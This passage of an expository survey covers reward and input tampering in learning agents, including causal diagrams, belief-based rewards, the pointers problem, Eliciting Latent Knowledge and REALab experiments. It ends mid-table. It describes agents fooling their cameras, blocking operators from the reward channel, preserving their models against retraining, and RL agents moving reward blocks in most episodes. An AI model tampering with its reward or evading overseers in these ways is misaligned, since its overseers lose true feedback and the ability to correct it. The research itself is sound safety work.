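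This matches the intuition about the picture, but somebody has to decide which features are relevant to the task. A camera aimed at the table may work properly for telling whether there is a sandwich but be useless for telling whether the sandwich is fresh.

### When the agent needs the same camera

The model lets the agent and the reward function share one observation, which gives the agent some reason to keep it accurate. An agent that covers its only camera can't see where the bread is. In the diagram, this reason appears as the path

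O_t → A_t → R_{t+1},

which runs through the agent's own decision and so concerns information.

Suppose instead that the robot has a camera on its head and the reward program uses another on the ceiling. The robot can cover the ceiling camera and still see, so its incentive to tamper is stronger. Even sharing a camera is weak protection, because the agent may not need to see once it has secured its reward. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. It stops driving, so it has little use for an accurate position.

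### Fake diamonds on the lens

The gridworld for this problem has one diamond, one rock and a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it, and another adds a fake rock. Everitt and Hutter compare the fakes to little pictures taped to part of the lens, which follow the agent as it walks. The view has room for four fakes, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

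A standard agent steps on the diamond tile until fakes cover its whole view, then walks to the goal area. If two goal tiles are in view, the program counts two diamonds there, though the board has only one. The table compares this plan with honest work under three kinds of reward function, once the agent has finished:

| Plan | Reward from the latest observation | Reward from the history | Reward from beliefs | Intended reward |
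|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the real diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cover the lens with fakes and go to the goal area | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The history and belief columns show what well-chosen functions of each kind would pay.

### Rewarding the whole history

A history-based reward function takes as input every observation and action so far. It can therefore check whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy, which always takes the same action after the same history, and reward the agent only while it follows that policy. On the diamond board, such a function rewards the agent for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. An agent that collects fakes instead gets no reward, whatever its camera shows.

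More generally, if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the input tampering problem (Claim 7). This is a real requirement, because in an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment a reliable policy usually needs observations that are informative about how the task is going.

The proof is of little practical use because it assumes the designers already have the policy. With four possible actions and ten steps, there are about a million action sequences, and on a predictable board this function rewards only one of them. Everitt and Hutter point out that it would typically be easier to program that policy directly. People use reinforcement learning because they can recognise a finished task without knowing the best way to do it. They need a function that rewards any way of finishing the task without tampering, including ways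 they haven't thought of.

A less restrictive function for the diamond board could reward the agent for diamonds in view unless it has ever stepped on the tile that makes fakes. That works because the board has only one such tile. In a kitchen, the designers would have to list the ways of fooling a camera, and a capable system may find one that isn't on the list.

History-based rewards can't prevent reward function tampering by themselves either. Once the agent installs a new function, the old one can no longer withhold the reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with current-reward-function optimization or one of the learning designs.

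### Hibbard's proposal

The alternative is to compute the reward from what the agent believes about the world. Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in reply to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. His first example was his dogs, which he couldn't see or hear as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy, based on his mental model of the kitchen rather than on anything he was observing. If he watched a film that evening, it would give him false observations, but he would use them to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

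Hibbard turned this into two steps. The agent first finds the single program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, weighing how probable q makes the observations against how long q is. It then computes

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the program's internal states. The utility function u_q applies to these internal states, which stand for hidden facts about the environment, and the agent averages over those it can't be sure of.

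The actions in h matter as much as the observations. If the agent knows that it switched on a delusion box, it can discount what the box shows. Hibbard returned to the idea in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which adds that such a utility function must depend on the entire history because the model does.

In the simpler of his two examples, the agent directly observes a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 at each step if it has correctly predicted the variable, and it can also set its own observation to whatever it likes. With an honest sensor, it predicts three steps out of four with certainty and guesses the other, so it averages

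(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If the agent keeps the delusion box on, it loses track of the variable and scores 0.5 on average, so it leaves the box off. An agent whose utility compared the prediction with the *observation* would keep the box on, because it could make the box display its own prediction and score 1 every time.

In the other example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent never observes directly and has to infer from two others. The variables follow a fixed pattern with a 1% chance of an error at each step. An agent that stopped observing would still predict well for a while, but its mistakes would accumulate, so Hibbard could prove that the agent doesn't use the box.

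Both proofs depend on the agent needing new information. Hibbard noted that if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, further observations have no value. The agent then has no reason to use the delusion box or to avoid it. He also acknowledged that he had demonstrated the approach in two examples and had not proved it for a broad class of agents.

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard proposed that they instead write a specification, which the agent later matches to something in its model. In the example with the unobserved variable, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one variable. For a real system, he imagined a goal such as keeping a particular person, John Smith, healthy, with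 text, images and recordings to identify him. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Hibbard assumed that matching algorithms would exist and didn't work out their details.

### Why a belief can resist a fake

Everitt and Hutter adopt Hibbard's suggestion. Their agent has a model that predicts future observations from past observations and planned actions. The model summarises the relevant past in a belief state, B_t. This may be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. A belief-based reward function takes B_t as its input instead of the latest observation.

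Suppose the belief state gives a probability of 0.2 that there is a sandwich on the table, and the reward equals that probability. The camera reports a sandwich 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. If the agent looks with a clear lens and the camera reports a sandwich, Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

If the agent has put a picture in front of the lens, the camera reports a sandwich in either case, and the result is

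0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2.

The agent knows what it did to the camera, so it learns nothing from the camera's report and its reward doesn't change. Looking through a clear lens doesn't raise the reward on average either, because the chance of good news balances the chance of bad news. The agent can expect a higher reward only if it makes a sandwich.

This protection doesn't come from a missing arrow. An appendix to the 2021 text gives the full diagram, in which beliefs depend on observations and observations on Θ^O. It therefore still contains the path

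A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → B_2 → R_2.

Influencing the sensor can still be an instrumental goal under the path criterion, depending on how the reward function uses the agent's belief. Suppose the function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's probability that there is a sandwich is at least 0.5, and that probability is now 0.6. If the agent looks through a perfect camera, it will learn the truth, so its expected reward is 0.6. If it covers the lens, its belief stays at 0.6 and it gets a reward of 1, so it does better by covering the lens. If the function instead gives the reward only when the probability is above 0.95, covering the lens gives no reward and looking still has an expected reward of 0.6, so the agent looks. Everitt and Hutter recommend this cautious version, which gives reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, and which can therefore give the agent a reason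 to produce evidence.

Their 2019 text had avoided the remaining path by attaching the reward to the state itself. The agent in that text uses its present beliefs to predict future states and adds up the rewards for those states, so its later beliefs aren't part of the sum. Everitt and Hutter argued that this agent would have no interest in philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which makes its user believe that the world is perfect. An agent with an accurate model would predict that tampering with its beliefs puts no diamonds in the goal area. They warned that an agent that scores its predicted future "mental states" could want such a machine. The 2021 agent does score predicted belief states, but it computes them with its present predictive model, so corrupting that model doesn't help it.

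A plan can score well in the agent's model and still turn out badly in the world. In practice, a program that searches for high-scoring plans often finds ones that exploit errors in the model. Everitt and Hutter reply that the search program is only one part of the agent, and that the agent as a whole, including its model, has no incentive to deceive itself. They expect these failures to be less dangerous than tampering, because an agent whose plans rely on errors in its model will usually be ineffective.

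### When the predictive model changes

A belief state is a string of numbers, and its meaning depends on the model that produced it. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model represents this as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose state 1 is a room with a sandwich, and the reward function returns the first number. Under the old model, an agent that is fairly sure there is a sandwich gets a reward of 0.9. Further training then produces the new model, which stores the numbers in the opposite order. The same confidence now gives a reward of 0.1, so the agent can get more reward by throwing the sandwich away. Its preferences have reversed, although neither the room nor the reward function has changed. This is another case of time-inconsistency, which an agent can again plan for or ignore.

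A TI-considering agent predicts that a changed model would lead it to act differently later. The path is

A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3,

where Θ^PM_2 is the predictive model at step 2. Claim 8 says that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It could also accept a new model if its reward function changed to match. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the present model would guide all its later actions, and Claim 9 says that it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

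Both options have drawbacks. Agents usually need to keep learning about the world, and a TI-considering agent may resist the training that would improve its model. The TI-ignoring agent accepts the training, but someone must then check that the reward function still interprets the new belief states correctly. If nobody checks and the numbers swap places, the reward function will misread them and the agent will throw sandwiches away.

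Freezing the model is one way round this, and a recent language-model experiment does something similar. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own false statements. They based part of the reward on probes, small classifiers that estimate from a network's internal activity whether a correction is sound. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so training the other copy couldn't change the representation the probes had been fitted to. The whole system, which also monitors answers and picks the best of 32 candidate corrections, cut the rate of false statements by 58%. About 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false statements before any correction.

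This only resembles belief-based reward, because the "beliefs" belong to the frozen copy, not the model being trained. The trained model still writes the text that the frozen copy processes, so freezing the copy doesn't stop the trained model from learning to write text that misleads the probes. The probes' standard of truth came from a larger model with web search.

### Comparison with the 2016 proposal

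Taylor and colleagues also wanted to score a state inside the system's learned model, by how close its features φ came to those of a reference state G with a real sandwich in it. Side by side, the two designs look like this:

| | Features φ (2016) | Belief-based reward (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | A short list of features of the model's state | The belief state |
| Where the score comes from | Closeness to the reference state G | Any function that reads the belief state correctly |
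| When training separates a sandwich from a fake | When some course of action would lead to different observations | When some possible future observation would reveal progress on the task |
| Use of the past | Features that change slowly from step to step | A summary of past actions and observations |
| Changes to the model | Not analysed | Claims 8 and 9 |

The third row contains nearly the same condition twice. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a difference only if that difference could show up in an observation. The diamond board meets this condition because the agent can remove the fakes. To predict what the agent will see through a clear lens, the model has to track where the diamond really is. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, none of the agent's later observations would depend on the diamond, and the model could stop representing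 it without its predictions getting worse.

A perfect delusion box that the agent never leaves produces the same observations as the real room, so a network trained only on prediction may give both the same belief state. If it does, a cautious reward function doesn't help, because it can't withhold reward for the box without also withholding it for the real sandwich.

The later work makes better use of the past. Taylor and colleagues tried to detect when the system entered the box by requiring features that can't change abruptly. But the full history also includes the action of plugging in the box, so a reward function based on the history can withhold reward permanently after that action. A belief state can also hold this information, though training it to make predictions may not ensure that it does. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and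 the belief state.

Hibbard's agent may also do better than a network trained only to predict the next observations. Its model is a single program that has to explain the whole history, including the time before the box. The program needs variables for the real room to explain the early observations, and it can keep computing those variables while the box is on. In Hibbard's examples, the agent discovers the environment's variables partly because their pattern resumes when it switches the box off. Whether belief-based reward still works with a permanent delusion box therefore depends on how the designers build and train the model, which the causal influence diagram doesn't show.

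The 2021 analysis also deals with changes to the model, which Taylor and colleagues hadn't discussed. Taylor and colleagues, however, used their reference state to give designers a method for constructing the score itself. Everitt and Hutter assume a reward function that can interpret the belief state but give no method for finding one.

Robotics researchers now use objectives much like the 2016 formula. The system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) receives an image of the goal, predicts how candidate actions would change its internal representation of the scene, and picks the actions whose predicted result is closest to its representation of the goal image. These planners show how well minimizing this distance works when no agent is trying to fool the camera.

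Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, used a task in which a ball must pass through a doorway to a goal in the next room. The encoder, the network that turns images into representations, can represent a ball just across the wall from the goal almost as if it were at the goal, though the ball still has a long way to go. When the planner used the raw distance between representations, it succeeded in 54% of 50 trials. The researchers then trained a small network to adjust the representations before measuring the distance, leaving the encoder and the predictive model unchanged. The small network learned, mainly from successful attempts, to treat later observations as closer to the goal, and success rose to 98%.

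In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) examined whether a model's representation contains the facts that decide success. In a block-stacking task, the robot's hand had to finish within 2 cm of its target. When they tried to read the hand's position from four models' representations, the typical errors ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 cm. Training one of the models to represent the hand's position cut its error from 3.2 to 0.14 cm. That alone did not improve its planning, but training it on the positions of both the hand and the block raised its success rate from about 30% to 35%.

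The condition in the table is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Even when a camera shows that a hand is 3 cm out of place, a model that predicts well may represent the hand's position too coarsely for the task. Both remedies relied on information from outside the model. One used a signal that the ball had reached the goal, and the other used recorded positions of the hand and block. A simulator can supply this information reliably, but for a sandwich in a real room it would have to come from a sensor or a person, which the system might be able to fool.

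## What the diagrams take as given: which variable is the goal

Belief-based rewards prevent input tampering only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly, a condition Everitt and Hutter state directly after Claim 9. If the function misreads some belief state as "there is a sandwich", the agent can earn reward by entering that state, without altering the camera, the model or the reward program. Everitt and Hutter add that a correct reading should be possible in principle, because an agent with no reason to tamper with its predictive model keeps a stable relation between states of the world and its own belief states.

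The designers may know that a correct reading exists without knowing which one it is. Suppose a belief state has only ten yes-or-no entries, so there are 1,024 possible belief states, and the designers know for 50 of them whether there is a sandwich. The other 974 can be classified in 2⁹⁷⁴ ways, all consistent with what the designers know. Another weakness, which Hibbard conceded in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, is that even a sound procedure for reading the model turns the model's errors into errors in the utility function.

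The other designs have the same gap. R(S_t; Θ_k) and R(S_t; Θ_*) both take a state as input, and Everitt and Hutter suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world, this could be the physical state of the entire universe. Θ_* would then have to specify which arrangements of particles are sandwiches. The diagram has nodes for the state and Θ_*, but it doesn't show how to find either in a learned model, which is one of the problems Everitt and Hutter leave open.

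### Two uses for a causal graph

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, begins with the worry that an assigned objective will often give a system an incentive for undesired behaviour, and uses causal models to analyse such incentives. The work on reward tampering uses them in the same way. Take the sandwich from the 2016 agenda:

sandwich → camera, scale and observer → reward

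If the modeller makes the sandwich the utility node, the camera can affect utility only through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the camera is to see better. If the utility node is instead the reward, a path to it runs through the camera, and the agent may gain by fooling the camera. The path criterion is correct for both graphs, but it doesn't show designers how to build a system that matches the first graph.

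Yudkowsky's 2016 problem called for the opposite use of causal language. An algorithm would start from the sense data, infer their hidden causes and pick the cause the designers mean. One simple rule would be to choose the last common cause of all three sensors' readings. This rule excludes a picture taped to the lens, which affects only the camera, and the cook, who affects all three sensors but comes earlier in the chain.

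However, a replica that looks and weighs the same as a sandwich occupies the same place in the graph. The rule identifies the object on the table, but not which of its properties the designers care about. The designers would have to give examples to specify that property.

### What the labellers labelled

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, asked what examples can achieve. Demski took the problem explicitly from the 2016 agenda and compared three ways to teach a system to build bridges. Each roughly corresponds to a design for handling reward.

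| Approach | What the system learns from | Counterpart | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Observations labelled "bridge" or "not a bridge" | Punishing a reinforcement learner for tampering | Nobody can list every fake in advance |
| Model-utility learning | Labelled states of a separately learned world-model | Scoring plans with the present utility function | "Whatever the labellers labelled" fits too |
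| Human hypothesis evaluation | The same, plus people's judgements of candidate goals | Maximising people's approval of each action | People have to understand the candidates |

The first approach has the same weakness as the labelled sandwich readings. The designers can label only the tricks they know about, such as playing a video of bridge-building to the camera, and the system may keep learning new ones while its classifier stays fixed.

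The second approach looks much better. The system learns a model of the world purely by predicting, and a separate classifier learns which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. If the system finds a trick that nobody has labelled, the classifier should reject it because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge.

Demski objects that the model also includes people. Somebody labelled the examples, so the classifier could learn "the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridges for this system". Like "whatever makes the button go down" in the strawberry case, this hypothesis matches even the mistaken labels, so the intended concept can never fit better. More negative examples don't help, because an example could only count against the hypothesis if it were labelled both "bridge" and "not a bridge".

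As a claim about fit, this is airtight. But learners also favour simpler hypotheses, and Demski's argument doesn't show which one is simpler. Suppose again that ten of 1,000 labels are wrong. A learner that expects the intended concept to be right 99% of the time needs

990 × log₂(1/0.99) + 10 × log₂(100) ≈ 81 bits

to account for the labels, while the labelling hypothesis needs none. A learner that trades fit against simplicity will therefore choose the intended concept only if it is at least 81 bits simpler to specify. If all the labels are right, the two hypotheses fit equally well and simplicity alone decides. A model that already uses the concept of a bridge for many predictions may make it very cheap to specify, so the labels can't guarantee the right goal but the learner may still find it.

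The argument also weakens if the rival hypothesis changes slightly. "What people *did* label" is consistent with every possible example, but it is a strange goal to plan towards, because a new bridge isn't in the training data. A system pursuing it might try to add entries to the data. "What people *would* label" is a more natural goal, and a more dangerous one because an undetected fake satisfies it, as with the replica sandwich. Negative examples can rule out "what a passer-by would call a bridge" but not "what a well-informed labeller would call a bridge".

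Demski's third approach tries to separate the intended goal from these rivals with made-up cases. The designers describe a world without people in which a structure crosses a river, and ask a person whether it is a bridge. The person says yes, although nobody in that world labelled anything. This rules out the original hypothesis, but the answer still comes from a person, so "what a person says when given this description" also fits the enlarged data. People could reject that hypothesis too if the system stated it openly, but the system would have to explain its learned concepts in terms people understand, which Demski described as a Pandora's box of its own.

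### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations. They found that such an agent can never distinguish the reward from what the reward is meant to report. If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

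In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can write "1" on a piece of paper and put it between the box and the camera. If the box reads 0.6, the agent still receives a reward of 1, which rules out the first hypothesis.

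Demski's labels leave the choice of goal open, but the result of this experiment supports the wrong one. The operators can't easily correct this. If they see the paper and send a reward of 0 from then on, an agent trying to maximise the signal would still expect that reward, and the agent learns that it should keep the operators away from the camera.

The argument requires an agent that plans far ahead, doesn't start out strongly favouring one hypothesis, and can experiment without risking much reward. Critics mainly object to a further premise, that the agent treats reward as evidence about what its goal is. An agent that came to care about the number on the box early in training might understand what the paper would do and leave it alone, because using it could change what the agent cares about. Defenders answer that if an agent does revise its idea of success to match the rewards it receives,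 it will act like a reward-maximiser whatever its deeper motives. The two sides disagree about how training forms goals, which the idealised argument can't settle.

Everitt and Hutter's designs avoid the problem by assumption. An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function doesn't learn its goal from the reward it observes. A direct learning agent learns from signals, but its designers choose the prior over Θ_*. The ambiguity returns if they include "the user wants the signal to be high" among the candidates.

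### When the agent changes its model

Both arguments assume that the learner's hypotheses include the intended goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens if the agent replaces the model in which its designers stated the goal. De Blanc wrote for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, five years before the agenda.

Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. A goal about percepts would avoid the crisis, because percepts keep the same form in every model. De Blanc rejected such goals, as Taylor and colleagues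 later did, because the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces its reward.

The proposed solution is a translation, φ, that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. A second map translates in the other direction. A computer searches for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. To test the maps on an action, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of the action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The translated states must also predict the same observations. The utility of a new state s is then

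U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′),

summed over the old states s′.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end with the corresponding end and split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old middle ones (0.503 and 0.496). The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as intuition suggests.

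De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. It also doesn't distinguish a thing from a good image of it. Suppose the fifth location is a booth with a picture of the right-hand wall. In the old model, only the right end produces that view, so matching the observations maps the booth at least partly to the right end and gives it some or all of the utility. Demski proposed getting around the crisis by keeping the labelled examples and relearning the goal in each new model. Nothing then needs to be translated, but this brings back the problem of what the labels mean.

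### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the independent researcher John Wentworth (2020) argued that the mismatch is there from the start, because people's goals refer to *their* model of the world. He represented a person as an ideal agent with a causal model and a utility function. Most variables in the model are latent, which means the agent infers them and never observes them directly. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the true values of these variables. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, even if they never find out whether the friend is.

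If an AI system asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, they will rank a world low when its news reports show mass graves, but they will not notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The system may then learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. The usual diagnosis is that the system has optimised people's estimate of their utility instead of the utility itself.

Wentworth points out that this diagnosis assumes there is a true value that the estimate could get wrong. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. Without an answer, an AI system can use the person's model, whose predictions may be wrong, or a better model, in which the person's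 utility function may be undefined.

Wentworth's partial reply is that the concept "tree" describes a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree reveals something about the others. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern because it helps with prediction. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* goes further and assigns rewards only to states defined by their observable consequences. Ghosts that make no difference to anything therefore can't affect the reward. This approach would also seem to assign the same reward to a real sandwich and a perfect, permanent simulation of one.

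Sandwiches pose a different problem from ghosts, though. A capable system will almost certainly have some representation of sandwiches, and its designers have to attach the goal to it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) acknowledges that readers had taken several related issues to be the main one, and credits Wentworth with stating a specific problem that nobody else had quite articulated. Wentworth took the name from Demski's posts, and the post doesn't mention the 2016 agenda.

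### A vault and a camera

The fullest analysis of the designers' difficulty is the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

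Christiano and colleagues note that this planning method is what Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimization. It doesn't stop the system from putting a screen in front of the camera. If the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because of the screen, some part of the predictor must represent the screen. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that knowledge by training a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

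The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two reporters fit those cases equally well. The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports what it finds. The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe and reports that. They differ only when something fools the person, and in those cases the training data contain either no label or a wrong label that favours the human simulator.

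Because the answers can't separate the two, Christiano and colleagues looked at penalising the simulator for how it computes them. For each penalty, they described a case in which it could fail:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator doesn't have to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's model is so large that translating it is the more complex job |
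| Computation time | The translator reuses work that the predictor has already done | The training questions are easy for a simulated person |
| Reliance on late stages of the prediction | The translator can answer before the predictor has worked out the video | A reporter stops once it is clear what the person will believe |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator fits only one predictor's internals | A simulator recognises its own predictor and gives nonsense answers for others |
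| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator makes up each story separately | A more elaborate simulator adjusts its stories to agree |

They illustrate the last row with numbers. Suppose a step in the plan looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. With this step, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. A person who doesn't understand the step considers both equally unlikely, at 1% each. The human simulator therefore divides the safe-looking cases evenly, reporting tampering in 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but hardly ever both together. Two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time, so the missing overlap is a sign that the reporter is simulating a person. But a reporter could also learn to detect and cancel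 such correlations.

These are worst-case arguments, so a counterexample only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues still found it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already has to understand the situation. They also thought the penalty on computation time might work with a well-chosen data set. For practical use, they suggested training many reporters with different penalties and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering.

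The report cites the 2016 agenda's topic as a related problem and says its own work could be a route to environmental goals. It also considers the agenda's proposal for slow, predictive features. Christiano and colleagues sympathised with the intuition behind this proposal but couldn't turn it into a promising approach. They thought de Blanc's translation between models was open to a counterexample like those in the table.

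### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made more progress in extracting world models from trained agents than in working out what the variables in those models mean. *General agents need world models* (2025) derives algorithms that recover a model of the environment from a sufficiently general agent, and they work even when the agent is much less competent than the theory assumes. But the environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, so the researchers have already defined its states. Such an algorithm can show how likely the agent thinks an action is to put a sandwich on the table, provided someone has already identified the states in which a sandwich is on the table.

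Experiments with learned representations, such as those of Prasad and colleagues and of Hara and Suzuki, also rely on labels from outside the model. Such labels don't answer Demski's argument, because a probe that predicts the source's labels fits the training data at least as well as one that detects the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project description by the research group EleutherAI, says there is still no surefire way to understand what trained models believe.

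Wentworth's formulation also remains in use. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) and *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (August 2026) both link to *The Pointers Problem*.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions whether the state and the reward function should be separate. Reinforcement learning describes the world with one component and evaluates it with another, as Everitt and Hutter's diagrams do with S_t and Θ. The paper proposes that both emerge together from the agent's goal, so what an agent distinguishes in the world depends on what it is trying to do. This could explain why a model trained only to predict may represent a goal-relevant fact poorly. But the proposal assumes the agent already has a goal, so designers would still need a way to give it the one they intend.

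## What trained agents do when tampering is possible

A causal influence diagram can show that an agent would gain by tampering with its reward, but not whether training will produce an agent that tampers. Experiments on this began in 2020 with agents in simulated rooms, and most of the recent ones use language models.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Most simulators rule out tampering because they compute the reward outside the simulated world and pass it directly to the agent. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform built at DeepMind where all feedback must instead pass through physical objects that the agent can disturb.

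The main device is a pair of blocks. A program writes a reward by placing one block a certain distance from the other, and the agent reads the reward by measuring that distance. If the program writes a 1 and the agent carries the block 20 units further away, the agent reads 21. The program corrects this at the next step by putting the block back. But if the agent moves the block that marks zero, every later reading is wrong too, because the program keeps measuring from where that block used to be.

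The agent never sees the true reward, which records how well it does the task. The difference between the values written and the values read measures the corruption. Kumar and colleagues had no principled way to tell an agent that seeks out the blocks from one that bumps into them by accident, so they recommend comparing each agent's corruption and task performance with a baseline. A false reading can stand for an edited program or for a supervisor whose preferences the agent has changed, since the learner receives the same numbers in both cases.

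In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received its rewards through the blocks, went directly to them, carried them around and ignored the apples. An imitation learner, which received a demonstrator's actions through the blocks instead of rewards, gathered apples and left the blocks alone.

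### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Everitt and colleagues had already shown in theory that an agent learns more reliably if it can get feedback about one state while it is in another. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed a related idea into a training method for neural networks.

Their method uses approval in place of reward. The supervisor scores an action by its overall desirability, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected approval and never adds up later rewards. The method also separates the action the agent takes from the action it learns about. Each step goes as follows:

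1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its own policy: an action a to carry out and a query k to ask about.
3. The action a changes the state to s′. The supervisor gives the approval δ(s, k), and the agent reads a possibly corrupted version of it, d.
4. The agent changes its policy's parameters, θ, according to its reading:

θ_new = θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

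The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. If k and a were always the same action, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method, which strengthens actions in proportion to the feedback they receive.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to pick an apple, which has an approval of 1, or to grab a block, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever the agent reads next.

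| What the feedback concerns | Average reading for "pick an apple" | Average reading for "grab a block" |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| An independent query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With independent queries, the agent still grabs the block half the time and inflates half its readings. But the inflation affects both queries equally, so the apple stays ahead by 1.

The guarantee requires the corruption to be additive and independent of the query. The reading must equal δ(s, k) + c, where c may depend on the new state but not on k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the corruption's contribution to the average update is

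E[c · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0.

The second factor averages to zero under any policy, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns what it would have learned from uncorrupted approval.

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, and that version needs a correction that a search for directed paths would miss. The policy influences both the query and the action, and it changes during training, so the query and the corruption can be correlated even though the query doesn't cause the corruption. Suppose the agent grabs the block 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second. Most queries about grabbing then fall in the first half, when the average corruption is 9, and most about apples in the second, when it is 1. Over all of training, the average reading is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 for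 grabbing and 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8 for apples, although the average reading for apples is 1 higher within each half.

The correction gives rarer queries larger updates, which removes the imbalance. In a two-action test with the same approvals and corruption, the researchers ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected algorithm favoured the right action at least four-fifths of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs for the uncorrected one and none for the algorithm that learned from approval of the action taken.

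The apple task gave these results, where an episode counts as tampering if the corruption ever exceeds 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewards through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
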